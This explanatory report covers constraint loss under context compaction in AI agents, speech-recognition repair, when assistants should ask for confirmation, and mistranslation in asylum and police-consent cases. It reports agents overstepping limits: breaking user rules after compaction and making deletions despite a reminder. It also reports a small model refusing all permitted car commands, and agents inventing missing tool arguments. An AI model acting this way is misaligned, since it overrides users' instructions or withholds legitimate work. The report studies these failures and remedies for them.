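A summary is more likely to keep a constraint that comes late in the conversation. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting, the summary kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because early constraints are further from the summarization prompt, which follows the conversation. When they halved the conversation to 50,000 tokens, the figures rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. The early constraints gained most, as expected if distance is the cause.

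Shorter conversations also have less to fit into the summary, which in these tests ran to only a few hundred tokens whether the original had 10,000 or 100,000. At 10,000 tokens, the best summarizers kept about 90% of constraints in the tool-use setting. But compacting early means a long task needs more summaries, and each one can lose something.

Users can make their constraints slightly more likely to survive by changing the wording. With gpt-oss-120b and the general prompt, 9.1% of plainly stated constraints survived in the tool-use setting. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0%, and both together raised it to 24.1%. Repeating a constraint also helped, with most of the benefit coming from the first ten repetitions and levelling off at around thirty, but few users would repeat themselves that often.

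Summaries generally dropped process constraints more often than other types. They kept preferences most often with OpenClaw's prompt, but even then they kept only 36% on average across the three settings.

### Frontier models on long tasks

Most of the summarizers in CONPACT were fairly small, and the researchers added most of the constraints artificially. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied larger models doing tasks that can take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. They varied when compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Starting earlier led to more summaries, up to an average of about 15 per run for GPT-5.4.

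Frequent compaction barely changed task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on one of the three benchmarks, where its score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

Compaction dropped the user's instructions, a harm that the first two models' scores alone might not reveal. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked each summary for these rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the prompt had explicitly asked the models to keep constraints that should persist.

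Losses can accumulate because each new summary is based partly on the previous one, and nothing in the conversation restores a rule that one summary omits. Some of the increase may instead reflect which models produced the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude also compacted less often, so the averages for later summaries come mostly from the two GPT models.

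### Real coding sessions, and why benchmarks miss the problem

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They used a language model to identify 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and to check whether each one survived in the next summary. About 81% did. With a second, stricter model, the figure was 75.5%.

| Kind of instruction | Share dropped |
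|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between stages | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Summaries therefore dropped instructions on how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The overall loss is far smaller than in CONPACT, where 83% of constraints disappeared. The real sessions involved different models, and many of the users' constraints described the product itself, which a summary of the work would naturally include. Users may also have repeated instructions that mattered to them.

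Ordinary benchmarks hide this kind of loss because the goal stays the same throughout and an agent can often recover forgotten product details from the files it has written. A rule such as "don't use the internet" may appear only in the conversation, in which case the agent can't recover it from its files. Saving the whole conversation to disk and telling the agent where to find it didn't improve scores. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent has little reason to search the old conversation for it.

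The second reason is that most scores measure whether the product works, and a program can pass all its tests even if the agent broke a rule while writing it. When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while the ordinary scores stayed flat. This doesn't show that compaction caused the violations, because longer runs have more compactions and also more chances to break a rule.

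A more direct comparison of dropped and kept instructions was inconclusive. After a summary dropped one of the program-rebuilding rules, agents broke that rule before the next summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary kept it. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that later came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Most of Claude's violating runs had broken a rule before the first compaction, so a lost instruction can't explain those early violations.

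A missing rule causes harm only if the situation it covers arises, so *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) ended each session with a request that would break the rule. For example, a company might forbid emailing documents to outsiders, and the user would later ask the agent to send one to an external lawyer. Across seven models and nine rules, the agents broke the rule in 0% of sessions with the full conversation and 30% after compaction. With no rule at all, the rate was 47%.

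The rate of rule-breaking after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Much of this variation came from the summaries, so an agent that seems careful may just be good at summarizing. In a test of five of the rules, GLM broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

Compaction had much less effect on rules that the models already tended to follow. Violations rose by 6 percentage points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit. Instructions like Yue's resemble the company policies, because training gives a model no reason to assume that this user wants to approve every deletion. But Chen deliberately used very short summaries. When the word limit rose from 15 to 300,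 the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to make the summary prompt ask for the constraints more explicitly. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests that developers write their own prompt if the default summary leaves out something the agent needs later. Wang and colleagues tried this in the chat setting by adding an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, so most constraints still disappeared.

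Storing the constraints separately worked much better. Wang and colleagues built an *extractor* that uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. It adds any new ones to a list. After each compaction, the software attaches this list to the end of the summary, so the summarizer can't drop it.

| Setting | Kept in the summary | Kept by the extractor | Compliant choices, summary only | Compliant choices, with the list |
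|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The extractor reads only the user's messages, which makes it fast. It took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token conversation.

Real instructions may be harder to extract than the test constraints, which began with "For the rest of this session", a phrase close to what the extractor looks for. Its prompt tells it to skip instructions that concern only the current task, and to keep an instruction only if it would still apply to an unrelated question several turns later. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" might fail that test, because it concerned one inbox and would expire once she gave permission. The retention scores also don't count passing remarks that the extractor wrongly records as standing rules. The extractor only adds to its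 list, so a constraint could remain there after the user has withdrawn it.

Chen tested a similar approach, which sets the rules aside and puts them back after every compaction. This reduced violations from 30% to 0% and added only about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions at the start of the conversation, were also safe because the software didn't summarize them. Users generally can't edit the system message, but some agents read a file of permanent instructions that serves the same purpose. After the incident, Yue's agent saved her rule in such a file. OpenClaw can also prompt the model to save notes before compaction, but the model then has to recognize which instructions are worth saving, and models often misjudge this when they summarize.

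The way stored instructions are presented may also matter. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested instructions that users had given in earlier sessions. Listing them under a heading that marked them as still in force raised the number of constraints satisfied from 10 of 19 to 18 of 19. With a general summary of the same notes, 8 of 20 were satisfied. On a harder set, the list raised the result from 8 of 19 to 15 of 19, and the general summary raised it to 12 of 18. With so few cases, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

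Developers can also train models to write better summaries. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, reward a summary when the agent behaves as it would have with the full conversation. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words in each case, using

D(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full conversation)),

where π is the model's probability distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. With a small model, this raised success by 4.6 percentage points on a research benchmark and 4.3 on a software one, compared with training on task success alone. In principle it should also teach a summarizer to keep side constraints, since dropping one changes what the agent does next. But those benchmarks measure task success, and a model would probably learn this only if its training tasks included constraints that affected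 its actions. RECAP also leaves the original task instruction out of the summary and keeps it word for word, which protects any limits stated there, though not those the user adds later.

A model may disregard a constraint even when the summary preserves it word for word, as shown by the 13 sessions in which the model made deletions after a reminder. Software that blocks the delete tool until the user approves would have prevented those deletions regardless of what the summary contained.

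## When to proceed, confirm or ask

An assistant that may have received the wrong words can act on its best guess, ask the user to confirm that guess, or ask for the missing information. A university team had to choose between these options for an app on Amazon's Alexa that guided people through recipes and home repairs. For *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI*, Asano, Hassan and colleagues (2025) sampled thousands of the app's conversations from 2023, and one of the researchers checked the transcripts by hand.

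Recognition errors occurred in 4.1% of users' utterances but 18.2% of conversations, because a conversation usually includes several utterances. If errors were independent, a user who spoke five times would have a 19% chance (1 − 0.959⁵) of at least one error. About half of the errors (51%) occurred while the user was searching for a task, when a wrong word can lead to the wrong recipe or repair.

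### Repairing a request from context

Alexa's recognizer gives the app up to five candidate transcripts. Asano and colleagues compared these with what the user was likely to say at that point in the conversation:

1. **Find the likely replies.** If the app has just offered three recipes, the user will probably name one of them. If nothing on such a short list fits, the app searches its full list of tasks.
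2. **Compare the candidates.** The app looks for a candidate transcript that almost exactly matches a likely reply. If there isn't one, it picks the candidate closest in meaning to a known task. If the recognizer's first choice wins, the app leaves it alone.
3. **Compare the sounds.** If no candidate looks plausible, the app converts the top transcript and the known tasks into speech sounds and looks for a long sequence that they share.

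In one example, the top transcript reads "how to camper for outdoor plants". The second step can replace it with a lower-ranked candidate that has "care" instead of "camper". In another, the transcript reads "how can I fix a leaky bathroom for sit". The third step matches the sounds to a known task, "how to fix a bathroom faucet", and replaces "for sit" with "faucet".

People can phrase the same request in many ways, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write about 160,000 variations of task titles in advance. The app could then recognize "How can a wood fence be built?" without waiting for a language model during the conversation.

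The method can recover more than a language model that reads only the top transcript, because it also uses the other candidates and the list of likely replies as evidence. By contrast, the warning prompt in the Korean study gave the model no new evidence about what the user had said.

Asano and colleagues tested the method on home-repair requests, alongside an earlier method that matches transcripts to a list of names.

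| | Errors repaired, earlier method | Errors repaired, new method | Corrections that were right, earlier method | Corrections that were right, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a task | 4% | 38% | 17% | 22% |
| Choosing an option | 47% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| Both together | 18% | 54% | 56% | 37% |

The new method's corrections were more accurate than the earlier method's in each situation but less accurate overall, because more than 80% of them were for searches, the harder kind of request. Fewer than half of the earlier method's corrections were for searches.

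An app could act on a correction fairly safely when the user was choosing from a short list, because 98% of those corrections were right. But nearly four out of five corrections to searches were wrong, so the live app asked "Did you mean…?" before using any correction.

In 41% of the search errors that the method failed to correct, every candidate transcript had the key phrase wrong, so the method could not have corrected them. When users made a request more specific or tried to correct the recognizer themselves, the app also sometimes interfered by changing the new wording to be closer to the options it had just offered.

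Users rated their conversations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.98 when the app repaired an error correctly and 2.89 when it left an error alone, a statistically significant difference. The average was lowest, at 2.29, when the app proposed a wrong correction, but this was not significantly different from 2.89 after the researchers adjusted for the length and date of the conversations. They conclude that wrong corrections did little harm, though a larger sample might show otherwise.

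The benefit of correct repairs is also uncertain. Conversations with no errors averaged only 3.13, yet people are unlikely to prefer a conversation with a repaired error to one with no error. Conversations with a successful repair were longer, so they may have come from people who were already getting on well with the app.

### A misheard confirmation

A question such as "Did you mean…?" helps only if the system recognizes the answer correctly. In May 2018, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs Alexa, had recorded a private conversation and sent it to someone they knew in Seattle. According to the AP news report *Amazon* (2018), the recipient, an employee of the husband's, told them he had received a recording of them discussing hardwood floors.

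In a July letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) attributed the incident to a series of errors:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like the "wake word" that activates the device.
2. Alexa interpreted what followed as a request to send a message, and asked "To whom?"
3. It matched more of the conversation to a name in the family's contacts, and asked whether that name was right.
4. It interpreted more of the conversation as the word "right", and sent the recording.

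The confirmation in the third step was supposed to prevent this. In the same letter, Amazon told the senators that Alexa confirms important actions, such as sending a message, before it takes them. The company called such incidents "exceedingly rare" and said it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. The true number may be higher, because people can't complain about a message they don't know was sent, and this family found out only because the recipient told them.

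The four errors were not independent. If they had been, and each had a 1% chance, all four would occur together once in a hundred million times. The family members were talking to one another and apparently didn't notice the device's questions, so once it was active, it could take anything they said as an answer. "Right" is also a common word in conversation. Recognizers can even insert false confirmations. Barański and colleagues found "okay" and "yes" in transcripts of audio where nobody had said them.

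A confirmation is safer if it doesn't depend on the same microphone and recognizer. For example, the device could send a notification to the user's phone and wait for a tap. If speech is the only option, the device could ask the user to say the recipient's name again, which is much less likely to come up by accident than "right". It could also treat an unclear answer as a no.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

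Whether to ask depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant has the request wrong now, and *q* the chance that it will still have it wrong after asking. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong action and *c* the cost of asking, which includes the user's time and annoyance. Proceeding costs p × L on average, and asking costs c + q × L. The assistant should therefore ask when

p × L > c + q × L.

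Suppose the assistant's best guess has a 0.2 chance of being wrong (p), asking lowers that chance to 0.02 (q), and asking is itself a loss of 2 (c). If the user has asked for a song and playing the wrong one is a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.2 from proceeding and 2.02 from asking, so the assistant should play its best guess. If the user wants to send a private message and sending it to the wrong person is a loss of 500, the expected loss is 100 from proceeding and 12 from asking, so the assistant should ask.

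If asking reduces the chance of error, the rule is equivalent to L > c ÷ (p − q). With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when the loss exceeds about 11.

The difference p − q measures how much the question helps. For the Echo, it was probably small, because the device was likely to misinterpret the answer as well. If q were 0.19 instead of 0.02, the expected loss would still be 100 for proceeding with the message and would be 97 for asking. Doing nothing would be better than either. A fuller rule would include the expected loss from not acting, which was zero for the Echo because nobody had asked it to send anything.

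The type of question matters too. For the chair order in the first section, an assistant could confirm its guess ("Thirty chairs, right?") or ask an open question ("How many chairs?"). A confirmation is quick to answer, but a distracted user may agree without listening. Suppose that confirming carries a penalty of 1 and leaves a 5% chance of error, while an open question carries a penalty of 3 and leaves a 1% chance. With p still at 0.2, the average penalties are as follows.

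| Loss from a wrong action | Proceed | Confirm | Ask an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.2** | 1.05 | 3.01 |
| 20 | 4 | **2** | 3.2 |
| 500 | 100 | 26 | **8** |

These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off applies to the spelling-out and reading-back that Ray and Barres tested. It added 21–28 seconds to a call and raised the success rate by 14–31 percentage points. If the caller's time is the only drawback, it is worthwhile when a wrong value would waste more than roughly one to three minutes of that time. A wrong email address could easily waste more.

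Estimating p is much harder. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a design guideline for AI products, gives the example of an assistant that is unsure whom to call. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person. Microsoft advises developers to build systems that can compute their own uncertainty. In a cascade, however, the language model may receive only "Call Bill G.", even if the recognizer scored "Bill C." almost as likely.

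When p is unknown, the possible loss is a better guide to whether to ask. Even if only 1% of requests are wrong and asking reduces that to 0.1%, a question that carries a loss of 2 is worthwhile when an error would carry a loss above about 222. An assistant could therefore always confirm the recipient of a private message, however clear the transcript looks. It could also read back numbers and negations, since errors in those words damage commands most often.

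A question is also useless if no answer to it would change what the assistant does. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) examines whether common training methods produce models that ask only when the answer would narrow the choice. It uses conversations about objects such as jackets. At each turn, the model can either name the object it thinks the user means or ask about one attribute, which carries a penalty of 0.1. If three jackets could fit the request and all are black, asking about colour leaves the same three.

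An assistant can sometimes avoid asking a question by making mistakes easy to notice and undo. Amazon's letter mentions a user in a busy kitchen who asks for a 30-minute timer and gets one for 13 minutes. Alexa normally states the time in its response, so the user can notice the mistake and repeat the request. This takes little time, but it protects the user only if they are listening. If an assistant states the recipient's name only after sending a message, the user hears the mistake too late to stop it.

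### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, gives much the same rule. The model should weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the "inconvenience" of a question. Before asking, it should try to fill any gaps from the context or from trusted sources, such as the user's files.

For low-stakes requests, stating an assumption is often enough. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to correct it if they meant another. But if someone asks who plays for "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean, unless it already knows which one they support.

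OpenAI wants more caution when an action is hard to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Showing the list reduces p because the user can check it, and archiving reduces L because the user can recover the emails.

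OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations of trivial actions, because users may get into the habit of approving everything. Each needless question then also makes the user less likely to catch a mistake when the assistant asks about something important.

The *Model Spec* also covers requests that seem to contain a mistake, such as when "the user might forget a 'not'". It says the model should lean towards asking before it takes any potentially harmful or expensive action. This would be good advice for a damaged transcript too, but the passage mentions only slips by the user, who may have mistyped or misremembered something, and doesn't mention that a speech recognizer or translator might have dropped the word. The advice also depends on the model detecting the mistake. It might detect one in "Do cancel the 9 am flight", but probably wouldn't in "Cancel the 9 am flight".

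The *Model Spec*'s examples of poor-quality input involve damage that the model can see. For example, if a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the medication's name instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen. But a transcript with the wrong drug name looks as clear as a correct one.

The model can at least find out that it is reading a transcript. OpenAI distinguishes a "standard" voice mode, which transcribes the user's speech, from an "advanced" one, in which the model receives the audio, and a system message indicates which is in use. However, OpenAI's guidance on voice covers style, such as accents, length and interruptions, and advises against repeating the user's prompt. Its example is small talk about walking a dog, where repetition would be annoying, but a model that applied this advice to commands might omit from its reply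 the "30 minutes" or "22 degrees" that would let the user catch an error.

This is the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the advice on ambiguous requests in the two later updates, from December 2025 and August 2026, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats the general principle that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

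For longer tasks, the *Model Spec* recommends agreeing on limits in advance and recording them in a structured form, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost. If the software kept this record outside the conversation, doing so would protect the user's limits from compaction in much the same way as the constraint extractor.

OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide*, written for developers of voice agents, includes sample instructions telling the model to respond only to clear audio or text, and to ask for clarification if the audio is noisy, partial, silent or unintelligible. OpenAI's *Voice prompting* adds that the model should ask the user about unclear audio rather than reason about it at length. The exact wording can matter. OpenAI found that changing "inaudible" to "unintelligible" in such an instruction improved the handling of noisy input.

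These instructions suit direct-audio models. In a cascade, the language model can't detect that the audio was noisy unless the recognizer passes on that information. *MSI-Bench* showed that even a direct-audio model may not detect that it has missed something.

### Whether models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested models on a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions. The models often identified ambiguity when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, but when simply asked to answer, they overwhelmingly did so without asking what the user meant.

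Supplying the models with relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. This is a concern for services like the farming advice lines, which search a collection of documents before answering. When one of them received "mosquitoes" instead of "mushrooms", it could still produce an answer, and a model that can answer has less reason to check the request.

Agents that use tools have a similar problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes several earlier tests. In one, all ten language models tended to ask too few questions, increasingly so as conversations got longer. In another, agents that lacked a required argument for a tool call tended to invent one. A voice assistant that does this could hide a recognition error. If the recognizer drops the "22" from "Set the temperature to 22", a call without a temperature would return an error, but a call with an invented one would go through.

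The same problem affects coding agents, which often receive incomplete instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that wrong assumptions can lead to worse results, unsafe tool use and wasted computing resources.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't necessarily fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Under the decision rule, the first kind of model asks even when p is close to zero, and the second asks without making q much lower than p.

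Li and colleagues therefore trained models with two rewards. The first measures how useful the user's reply was:

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

A separate model, kept fixed during training, supplies both probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the question was too vague to get a useful reply, the reward is close to zero. The second reward trains the model to decide when to ask, using labels for whether the original query was ambiguous.

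Those labels would be hard to apply to a damaged transcript. "Order thirty chairs" isn't ambiguous, even if the user said "thirteen", so a model trained only on ambiguous wording would learn to place the order. Developers could instead train the model on real recognition errors and use what the speaker said to determine the correct answer. The model might then learn which requests are worth checking even though they look clear.

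*AgentAbstain* offers a test for both kinds of failure by pairing situations in which an agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should act. An agent that asks about everything couldn't get a good score, because it would do badly in the situations where it should act.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked a question when the other person's wording was ambiguous. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, because it kept the conversation short, and it rarely caused trouble later. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. The language models didn't use this strategy, although models designed to reason before answering asked more questions than others.

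Acting first and checking afterwards is sensible when the action is easy to reverse and the user can see or hear the result. An assistant could dim the lights and then ask whether that is dark enough, but it should not handle a bank transfer this way.

### Voice commands in a car

A car's voice assistant has to make several of these decisions, and some mistakes are dangerous. In September 2026, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested five models on 202 written scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a command, the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and the available tools. The model had to choose one of seven responses:

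- carry out the command
- refuse
- ask for clarification
- ask for confirmation
- leave the action to the driver's manual controls
- start an emergency response
- make no tool call, because the car lacks the required function

The right choice depends on the situation as well as the words. If a passenger says "Unlock all doors" in a parked car, the assistant should ask for confirmation. If the driver says "Turn off lane assist" at highway speed, it should leave that to the driver.

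| Model | Right decision | Failed to ask for clarification | Failed to ask for confirmation | Acted when it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 10% | 5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 25% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 45% | 55% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 70% | 100% | 3.7% |

Only 20 scenarios called for clarification and 20 for confirmation, so each failure adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate for its category. The differences in overall accuracy among the top three models could be due to chance.

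A model that failed to ask may have refused the command, for example, instead of carrying it out. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, rarely acted when it shouldn't have, partly because it refused 17 of the 41 commands that it should have carried out. With only general safety advice in place of detailed rules, it refused all 41 and carried out none of the commands that it shouldn't have. The detailed rules raised its share of right decisions from 28.2% to 40.1%, but they also led it to carry out six commands that it shouldn't have.

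The test may overstate how well the models would do in a real car. Afroze and colleagues used the same detailed rules to instruct the models and to decide which responses were correct, so the main results measure how well each model applies rules it has been given. A product without such rules would probably do worse.

The researchers also assume that the model receives a perfect transcript, which is unlikely with road noise and several people talking. Suppose the driver of a parked car says "Don't unlock the doors" and the recognizer drops the "don't". The model then receives a clear request from an authorized person, and unlocking the doors may be correct under the rules even though the driver wanted the opposite.

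Afroze and colleagues recommend a separate program that checks permissions and the state of the vehicle before any command takes effect. It could stop the doors from unlocking at highway speed, whether the driver gave that command or the recognizer produced it by mistake. It couldn't detect a misheard command that the car is allowed to carry out, such as unlocking the doors while parked, so the assistant also needs some sign that the transcript may be wrong. In the benchmark, the model already receives a warning when a command might be a replayed recording. A similar warning when the recognizer has low confidence in a word would give the model a reason to ask before unlocking the doors.

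## Who answers for a mistranslated or misheard statement

When nobody catches a changed word, the person whose words were changed often suffers the consequences. A US court denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan because her written application didn't match her first interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but the written statement seemed to mention other people. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had turned "I" into "we".

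This account comes from Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) and is based on what Mirkhail told the reporter. The article doesn't name the woman, the court or the tool, and it doesn't quote the ruling or the original Pashto. So an outsider can't check whether the tool made the error, whether the judge had other reasons, or what happened to the claim afterwards.

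If Mirkhail is right, the judge had a second version of the story to compare with the translation, which is necessary for detecting errors that the translation itself doesn't reveal. The comparison exposed a difference but couldn't show which version was wrong, and the judge blamed the applicant. An AI model that screened applications for inconsistencies could make the same mistake, because "we" looks no more suspicious than "I".

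Nobody knows how common such cases are. Ariel Koren, who founded the network, told the news site Context in 2023 that one of its translators had seen problems with machine translation in an estimated 40% of his Afghan asylum cases. A member of the network's Afghan team predicted in Rest of World that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if officials relied on machines. Neither figure comes from a systematic count.

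Context also describes a Brazilian man in immigration detention in California who couldn't read. He dictated his asylum papers to a tablet, and an app translated them into English, but he had no way to check the form himself. A translator who later worked with him found wrong place names and reversed sentences in the form sent to the court. She thinks these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get released.

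British tribunals have disagreed about how much to expect of people whose words are mistranslated. Durdiyeva (2026), in *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice*, studied 271 decisions of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals. Most of the language disputes she describes involve human interpreters. One judge ruled that an applicant shouldn't answer for a mistake by a translation company that the applicant's lawyers had hired. Another found it wrong to rely on an applicant's statement that he was happy with the interpreter, since he was illiterate and spoke no English. But in a third case, the applicant's lawyer hadn't questioned the applicant at the hearing about a possible interpreting error, and the judge held that it was too late to call the outcome unfair.

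Sometimes the government itself recommends translation software. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, cites a 2023 news report that the UK Home Office required refugees to complete a form of more than 50 questions in English. The Home Office suggested online translation tools to those who couldn't, and warned that it might treat a claim as withdrawn if they didn't return the form within 20 working days.

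### Wrong pronouns in transcripts

Speech recognizers change pronouns too. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examines about 65 minutes of conversation by thirteen young British men with regional accents, each recorded on his own microphone in a quiet room. The recognizer, a version of Whisper designed to invent less text, made 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the transcripts.

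The recognizer replaced and omitted pronouns more often than any other kind of word, probably because people barely pronounce them in casual speech. Many of these errors occurred in garbled passages, where a reader would suspect a problem. But in seventeen cases, or about one every four minutes, it swapped one pronoun for another in a passage that was otherwise correct, as when "both of us" became "both of you".

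Overall, 26.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original words. Organizations usually rely on a person to catch these errors. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the errors in pronouns and place names, even though the audio was good. The researchers missed several errors in their own first reviews, despite their training in phonetics. Reading a transcript while listening can lead people to hear the words in the transcript instead of the words spoken.

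### Asking for consent through a translation app

American courts have had to decide whether a driver consented to a search when a police officer asked through Google Translate. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids a search without a warrant, but the police may search a car if the driver consents. The government then has to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given".

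In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered a traffic stop in which the driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English and the state trooper spoke no Spanish. The trooper typed questions into a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the translations from the screen. The trooper testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and had pointed to his eyes and then to the car. The trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

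Google Translate gave "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" for "Can I search the car". The verb *buscar* usually means "to look for", and according to an interpreter's evidence, Google Translate turned the Spanish sentence back into English as "Can I find the car". Two professional interpreters testified that a Spanish speaker would have to guess what the trooper meant. On the dashboard recording, just before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora says in Spanish that something is in front of the car, and then "¿Cómo?" ("What?"). The trooper typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes."

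The recording preserved Cruz-Zamora's answer but not the question, because nobody had saved what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. One interpreter counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. The judge concluded that the government hadn't proved consent, and excluded the drugs as evidence.

The government also argued that the mistake was Google's and that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, since someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter either. The judge rejected this. It might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get permission for an otherwise illegal search, especially when the trooper admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The trooper had chosen the tool, so the government couldn't blame Google for the error.

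Other courts have reached different results. *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, a legal blog post, quotes at length from *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, a 2021 case from Pennsylvania. Google Translate had turned the officer's question into a statement that he would like to search, which is harder to refuse. The judge found no valid consent but upheld the search under a separate rule for vehicles. In July 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, accepted as consent a driver's nod in reply to a question he had read in Google Translate.

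| Case | How the officer asked | Driver's response | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna (Texas, 2017) | In English, then "Puedo buscar?" with gestures | Opened the trunk | Evidence allowed |
| Cruz-Zamora (Kansas, 2018) | Probably "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" | "Yeah", after repeated confusion | No valid consent, evidence excluded |
| Ramirez-Mendoza (Pennsylvania, 2021) | A statement with the verb *registrar* | No clear sign of agreement | No valid consent, search lawful on another ground |
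| Ceja-Torres (Sixth Circuit, 2025) | A translated question, exact Spanish not given | Nodded, after answering other questions without confusion | Consent valid |

The courts looked mainly at whether the driver seemed to understand, and less at whether the translation was good. The Spanish verb *registrar* shows why translation quality is hard to judge in court. It can mean "to register" or "to search", and Spanish speakers do use it for searching a car. In the Pennsylvania case, the government offered no evidence of the second meaning, so the judge wouldn't assume it. In the Sixth Circuit case, Ceja-Torres submitted screenshots of "search" becoming the Spanish for "register" as examples of bad translation. Translating a sentence back into English can therefore make a correct translation look wrong, as well as miss an error.

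The two courts also treated missing evidence in opposite ways. In Kansas, the lack of a record of the question counted against the government. In the Sixth Circuit, the court dismissed the driver's concern as hypothetical because there was "no evidence of mistranslation here". The difference is partly because an appeals court overturns a trial court's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong. Still, a driver who reads a question on an officer's phone can't easily produce evidence of what it said.

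### A rule that requires human review

These rulings came after the harm. A regulation can instead say in advance who has to check a translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a US health care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, among others. Under a 2024 rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any of these conditions applies:

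- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
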